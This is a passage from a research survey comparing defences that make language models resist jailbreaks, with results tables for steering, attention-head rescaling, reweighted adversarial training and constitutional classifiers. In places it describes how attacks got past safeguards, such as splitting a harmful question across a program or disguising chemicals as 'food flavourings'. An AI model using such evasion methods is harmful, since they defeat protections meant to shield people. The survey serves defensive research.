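*Safety steering* alters a language model's *activations*, the vectors that its layers produce, to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. The simplest version adds the same vector to the activations for every request, which also makes the model refuse more harmless ones. AlphaSteer instead learns a linear correction that barely changes the activations for harmless requests.

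In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained AlphaSteer for Mistral-7B on a growing list of attack families and tested it on six. An automated grader scored how specific and harmful the answers were, with lower scores indicating safer answers.

| Attacks used in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.34 | 74.67 | 51.34 | 62.86 | 65.49 | 40.59 |
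| GCG | 8.78 | 35.78 | 27.13 | 38.47 | 41.26 | 18.80 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.12 | 1.89 | 24.39 | 37.45 | 38.38 | 16.67 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.43 | 1.52 | 4.21 | 35.66 | 36.72 | 16.38 |
| All six | 8.22 | 1.84 | 3.40 | 7.77 | 7.20 | 6.75 |
| None (simulated states) | 7.10 | 1.35 | 3.21 | 6.31 | 6.69 | 6.92 |

Training on GCG alone lowered the PAIR score from 62.86 to 38.47, so some of the protection carried over. Adding AutoDAN and GPTFuzz lowered it only to 35.66. It fell to 7.77 only when training included all six families. This fits coverage error, since adding more families other than PAIR helped little against PAIR. But the last step added three families at once, including TAP, a close relative of PAIR, so the table does not show whether training needed examples of PAIR itself.

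### Simulating jailbreaks inside the model

The last row of the table is for a method that Chen and colleagues designed to work without any jailbreak prompts. It starts from the activations $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of a direct harmful request that the model refuses, and adds a vector to them:

$$h_{\mathrm{adv}} = h_{\mathrm{ref}} + R\,v.$$

Here $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $R$ sets the size of the change. The method looks for 512 directions that differ from one another and cause large, consistent changes in a later layer. On Mistral-7B, 267 of the 512 made the model comply with an average harmful request.

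A small network $f$ learns to give refusal states a higher value than other states. When the model is in use, the defence moves the activations uphill on $f$ in 20 steps of

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,\nabla f(h).$$

Training the steering network $f$ follows the min-max pattern of adversarial training and alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for directions that lead to states where the gradient of $f$ is small, because steering would barely move those states. The outer step retrains $f$ to have a large gradient at those states and almost none at ordinary requests.

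When training included 1,000 direct harmful requests and no jailbreaks, the PAIR score fell to 6.31. None of the six attack families appeared in training. However, Mistral-7B with the defence refused 20.7% of harmless borderline questions, compared with 1.7% without a defence and 25.6% with AlphaSteer. The defence's true refusal rate on such questions may be higher, because 500 training examples came from the same benchmark.

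The improvement over AlphaSteer could come from the simulated states or the more flexible network. When Chen and colleagues replaced the network with a one-step linear correction like AlphaSteer's, the PAIR score was 7.75. If they trained this version on the same simulated states, as the purpose of the comparison suggests, the states account for nearly all of the improvement.

The adversarial search also mattered. In an experiment on Llama-3-8B, robustness improved more slowly and levelled off at a worse score when Chen and colleagues chose directions without checking whether the current network could already correct them. Searching only for states that make the model begin with a set phrase, such as "sure, here is the step", also gave worse results than the full method. The attack in continuous adversarial training is similarly narrow, since it targets a single given answer.

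To check whether the simulated states resembled real jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues took the ten directions in which the activations of each attack family vary most. With $P$ for the projection onto those directions, the coverage of a simulated state $h$ is

$$\frac{\lVert P h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2},$$

and the reported figure is the average over the 20 simulated states with the highest values. It rose for all six families during full training and stayed low without the adversarial search. The measure is generous, because 20 nearly identical states could score close to 1 while imitating a single jailbreak. Chen and colleagues describe it as a proxy and do not claim that it proves what caused the robustness.

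This method never changed the list of harmful requests, so by the definitions of the two errors, the improvement came from a better inner search over a larger perturbation set. Coverage of the model's internal states mattered, but the search provided it without new prompts. However, Chen and colleagues expect the search to miss requests written in ciphers, and the GCG score rose from 7.10 to 15.54 when an attacker with access to $f$ optimised GCG suffixes against the defended model.

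### Fifteen plain requests

The second study, *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found that a defence needed hardly any variety. Its method selects 20% of a language model's *attention heads*, the parts that move information between tokens, and multiplies the output of each by a factor between 1/5 and 5 that depends on the input. It learns the choice of heads and the factors together, from harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with the model's usual answers. Training does not search for damaging changes.

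Obidov and colleagues trained the module on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples and varied the kind of harmful example. They tested five models on 2,115 harmful prompts from nine attack types and on 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models.

| Harmful training examples | Rejected, all nine types | Rejected, human-written jailbreaks | Rejected, PAIR | Harmless questions refused |
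|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2 | 57.2 | 48.9 | 8.6 |
| 15 plain requests | 96.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 10.3 |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.3 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 11.1 |
| 15 GCG prompts | 97.2 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 11.4 |
| 5 of each | 96.6 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 10.1 |

A model trained only on plain requests rejected 96.44% of attacks, and one trained on all three kinds rejected 96.58%, so the added variety made no visible difference at this size. The plain requests contained no jailbreaks, which left eight of the nine attack types outside the first model's training set.

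The kind of example still mattered. Human-written jailbreaks cut the failure rate on PAIR to 1.5%, compared with 6.2% for plain requests, although PAIR was new to the defence in both cases. The mixed set may have done worse than the set of 15 because it contained only five human-written jailbreaks.

### What could reconcile the two results

The choice of attacks explains part of the difference. Six of the nine types in the AttentionSwitch tests optimise strings of tokens, as GCG does, and the undefended models already rejected most of those prompts. The average over all nine is therefore a poor measure of robustness to natural rewordings. The choice of attack also mattered in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), where one safeguard let through 3% of attempts from a genetic search but 19% from an attack driven by a language model, even though the second attack tried far fewer candidates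 per request.

But the two studies' results also conflict on PAIR alone. AlphaSteer left a high PAIR score after training on three other attack families, while AttentionSwitch rejected 93.8% of PAIR prompts without training on any attack family. A stronger starting point does not explain this either, because one of the five models, OpenChat-3.5, rejected 30% of PAIR prompts without a defence and 89% after training on plain requests.

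AttentionSwitch rejects fewer PAIR attacks when the attacker can respond to the defence. In a separate test, Obidov and colleagues let PAIR revise its prompts using answers from the defended models, which had been trained only on plain requests. The models rejected 81.5% of attacks on average, so they failed about three times as often as in the main test. They still did much better than undefended models, which rejected 48.9%.

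How well a defence generalises from the same examples therefore seems to depend on the method. Obidov and colleagues trained ASGuard, an earlier defence that also rescales attention heads, on the same 30 mixed examples. It rejected 79.5% of attacks, compared with 96.6% for AttentionSwitch. When AttentionSwitch used fixed scaling factors instead of ones that depend on the input, it rejected 82.9%. AlphaSteer may learn corrections close to the attacks it has seen, in which case it needs wide coverage more than AttentionSwitch does.

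It is also possible that AttentionSwitch mainly strengthens a refusal mechanism that already works, since the undefended models rejected about 90% of plain harmful requests. If a jailbreak weakens this mechanism without removing it, a module that learns to strengthen it on plain requests could also help against many jailbreaks. Research on models that process both images and text provides some evidence for a shared mechanism. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) estimated a "jailbreak direction" in the activations from one category of harmful content and used it to defend against four others. The average attack success rate was within 1.8 percentage points of the rate with the study's main direction. However, those tests changed the subject of the request more than the style of attack. AlphaSteer also works on activations, so acting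 inside the model is not enough.

Neither study tested the other's method, and the two studies used different models, graders and attacks. Training AlphaSteer and AttentionSwitch on the same plain requests for the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

The AttentionSwitch result also may not apply to training the whole model. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 mixed examples, the models rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests, because they had mostly learned to refuse everything. By contrast, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense refusals and a much larger share of ordinary conversations reduced past-tense failures and had only modest side effects.

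### Giving hard examples more weight

Another approach keeps both the prompts and the attack but changes how much each prompt counts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* proposes this under the name WARDEN. Let $P_n$ be the training set with equal weight on every example, and let $L$ be the loss after the attack. Leaving out a term that stabilises the calculation, the objective is

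$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q:\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_n)\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[L].$$

The maximum is over other weightings of the data, and $\epsilon$ limits how far they can differ from equal weights. The solution gives example $i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(L_i/\tau)$, so a smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to examples with high losses. Suppose 99 prompts have a loss of 1, one has a loss of 5, and $\tau = 2$. The prompt with the higher loss then receives 6.9% of the total weight instead of 1%.

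WARDEN uses the same attack as before, so it does not directly change the inner-maximisation error. It acts only on the part of the data-approximation gap that comes from wrong proportions. If past-tense requests make up 1% of the training set and 7% of real use, reweighting can correct the imbalance, whether it arose by chance or from the way the developer collected the data. If the training set contains no past-tense requests, their weight stays at zero, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite for any $Q$ that assigns probability to a prompt outside the training set. The paper acknowledges that reweighting observed examples gives no guarantee against substantially different attacks.

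The experiments used 40 HarmBench requests and four attacks: direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The two variants of continuous training in the table below were trained only on embedding attacks, so these text attacks differed from the ones used in training. CAPO is the variant that learns from preferences between answers.

| Model and base method | Attack success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
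|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama3-8B, continuous training | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

These rows are for the version that recalculates $\tau$ at every training step. A version that learns $\tau$ gradually lowered the attack success rate on Llama3-8B to 0%, but the model then answered only 65% of the harmless requests. On Mistral-7B, reweighting more than halved the attack success rate with little extra refusal, which suggests that ordinary averaging had given too little weight to some difficult prompts already in the training set. On Zephyr-7B, much of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests overall. In tests of CAPO on Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was lowest at about $\epsilon = 0.1$ and rose at larger values, which put more emphasis on difficult prompts.

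### Large collections of synthetic prompts

Developers had tried to widen coverage with generated prompts well before distributional adversarial training. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) generated prompts to fill a grid of attack styles and kinds of risk, then fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on them. The model became more robust, and its helpfulness score, a broader measure than the share of harmless requests refused, fell by 0.5%. *Rainbow Teaming* then ran the same generator against the fine-tuned model, which tests for remaining weaknesses but not for protection against prompts from another source.

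*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected tactics that people had used in real conversations with chatbots, instead of defining attack styles by hand. According to *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), the resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompt-response pairs, and its generator combined tactics from about 5,700 clusters. The dataset also contains harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, to discourage over-refusal. To isolate the effect of variety, a developer would have to keep the number of prompts fixed and draw them from fewer tactics.

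*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defence on different sets of two or three attack methods, drawn from five, and tested it on other kinds of attack. Training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected well against the unseen attacks, while training on PAIR and FlipAttack generalised less. As with the human-written jailbreaks in the AttentionSwitch tests, the choice of training attacks may matter as much as their number.

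### Classifiers trained on generated conversations

Some developers also train separate models to screen conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which starts from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on those topics. Other steps translate and paraphrase them and apply known jailbreaks, alone and in combination, and a language model also invents new attacks. This process can produce many rewordings that a fixed list of prompts would lack.

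In automated tests on chemical weapons, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Human testers, a more independent source of attacks, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found no jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But they were testing an earlier prototype that refused far more often, so the 0.38-point increase does not apply to it.

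*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two kinds of attack that got past the earlier classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and asks the model to reassemble them. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavourings".

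Their main remedy was to have one classifier read the question and answer together. An output classifier that reads only the answer may be unable to tell that a text about food flavourings concerns chemicals, however many examples it trains on. The new classifier needed no special training. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. The earlier rate would give about four in 226,000, so the improvement could be partly luck.

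The final system in the 2026 paper flagged 0.05% of real traffic. This rate is not comparable with refusal rates on suspicious-sounding questions, because most real traffic is unrelated to the forbidden topics. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the paid testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.
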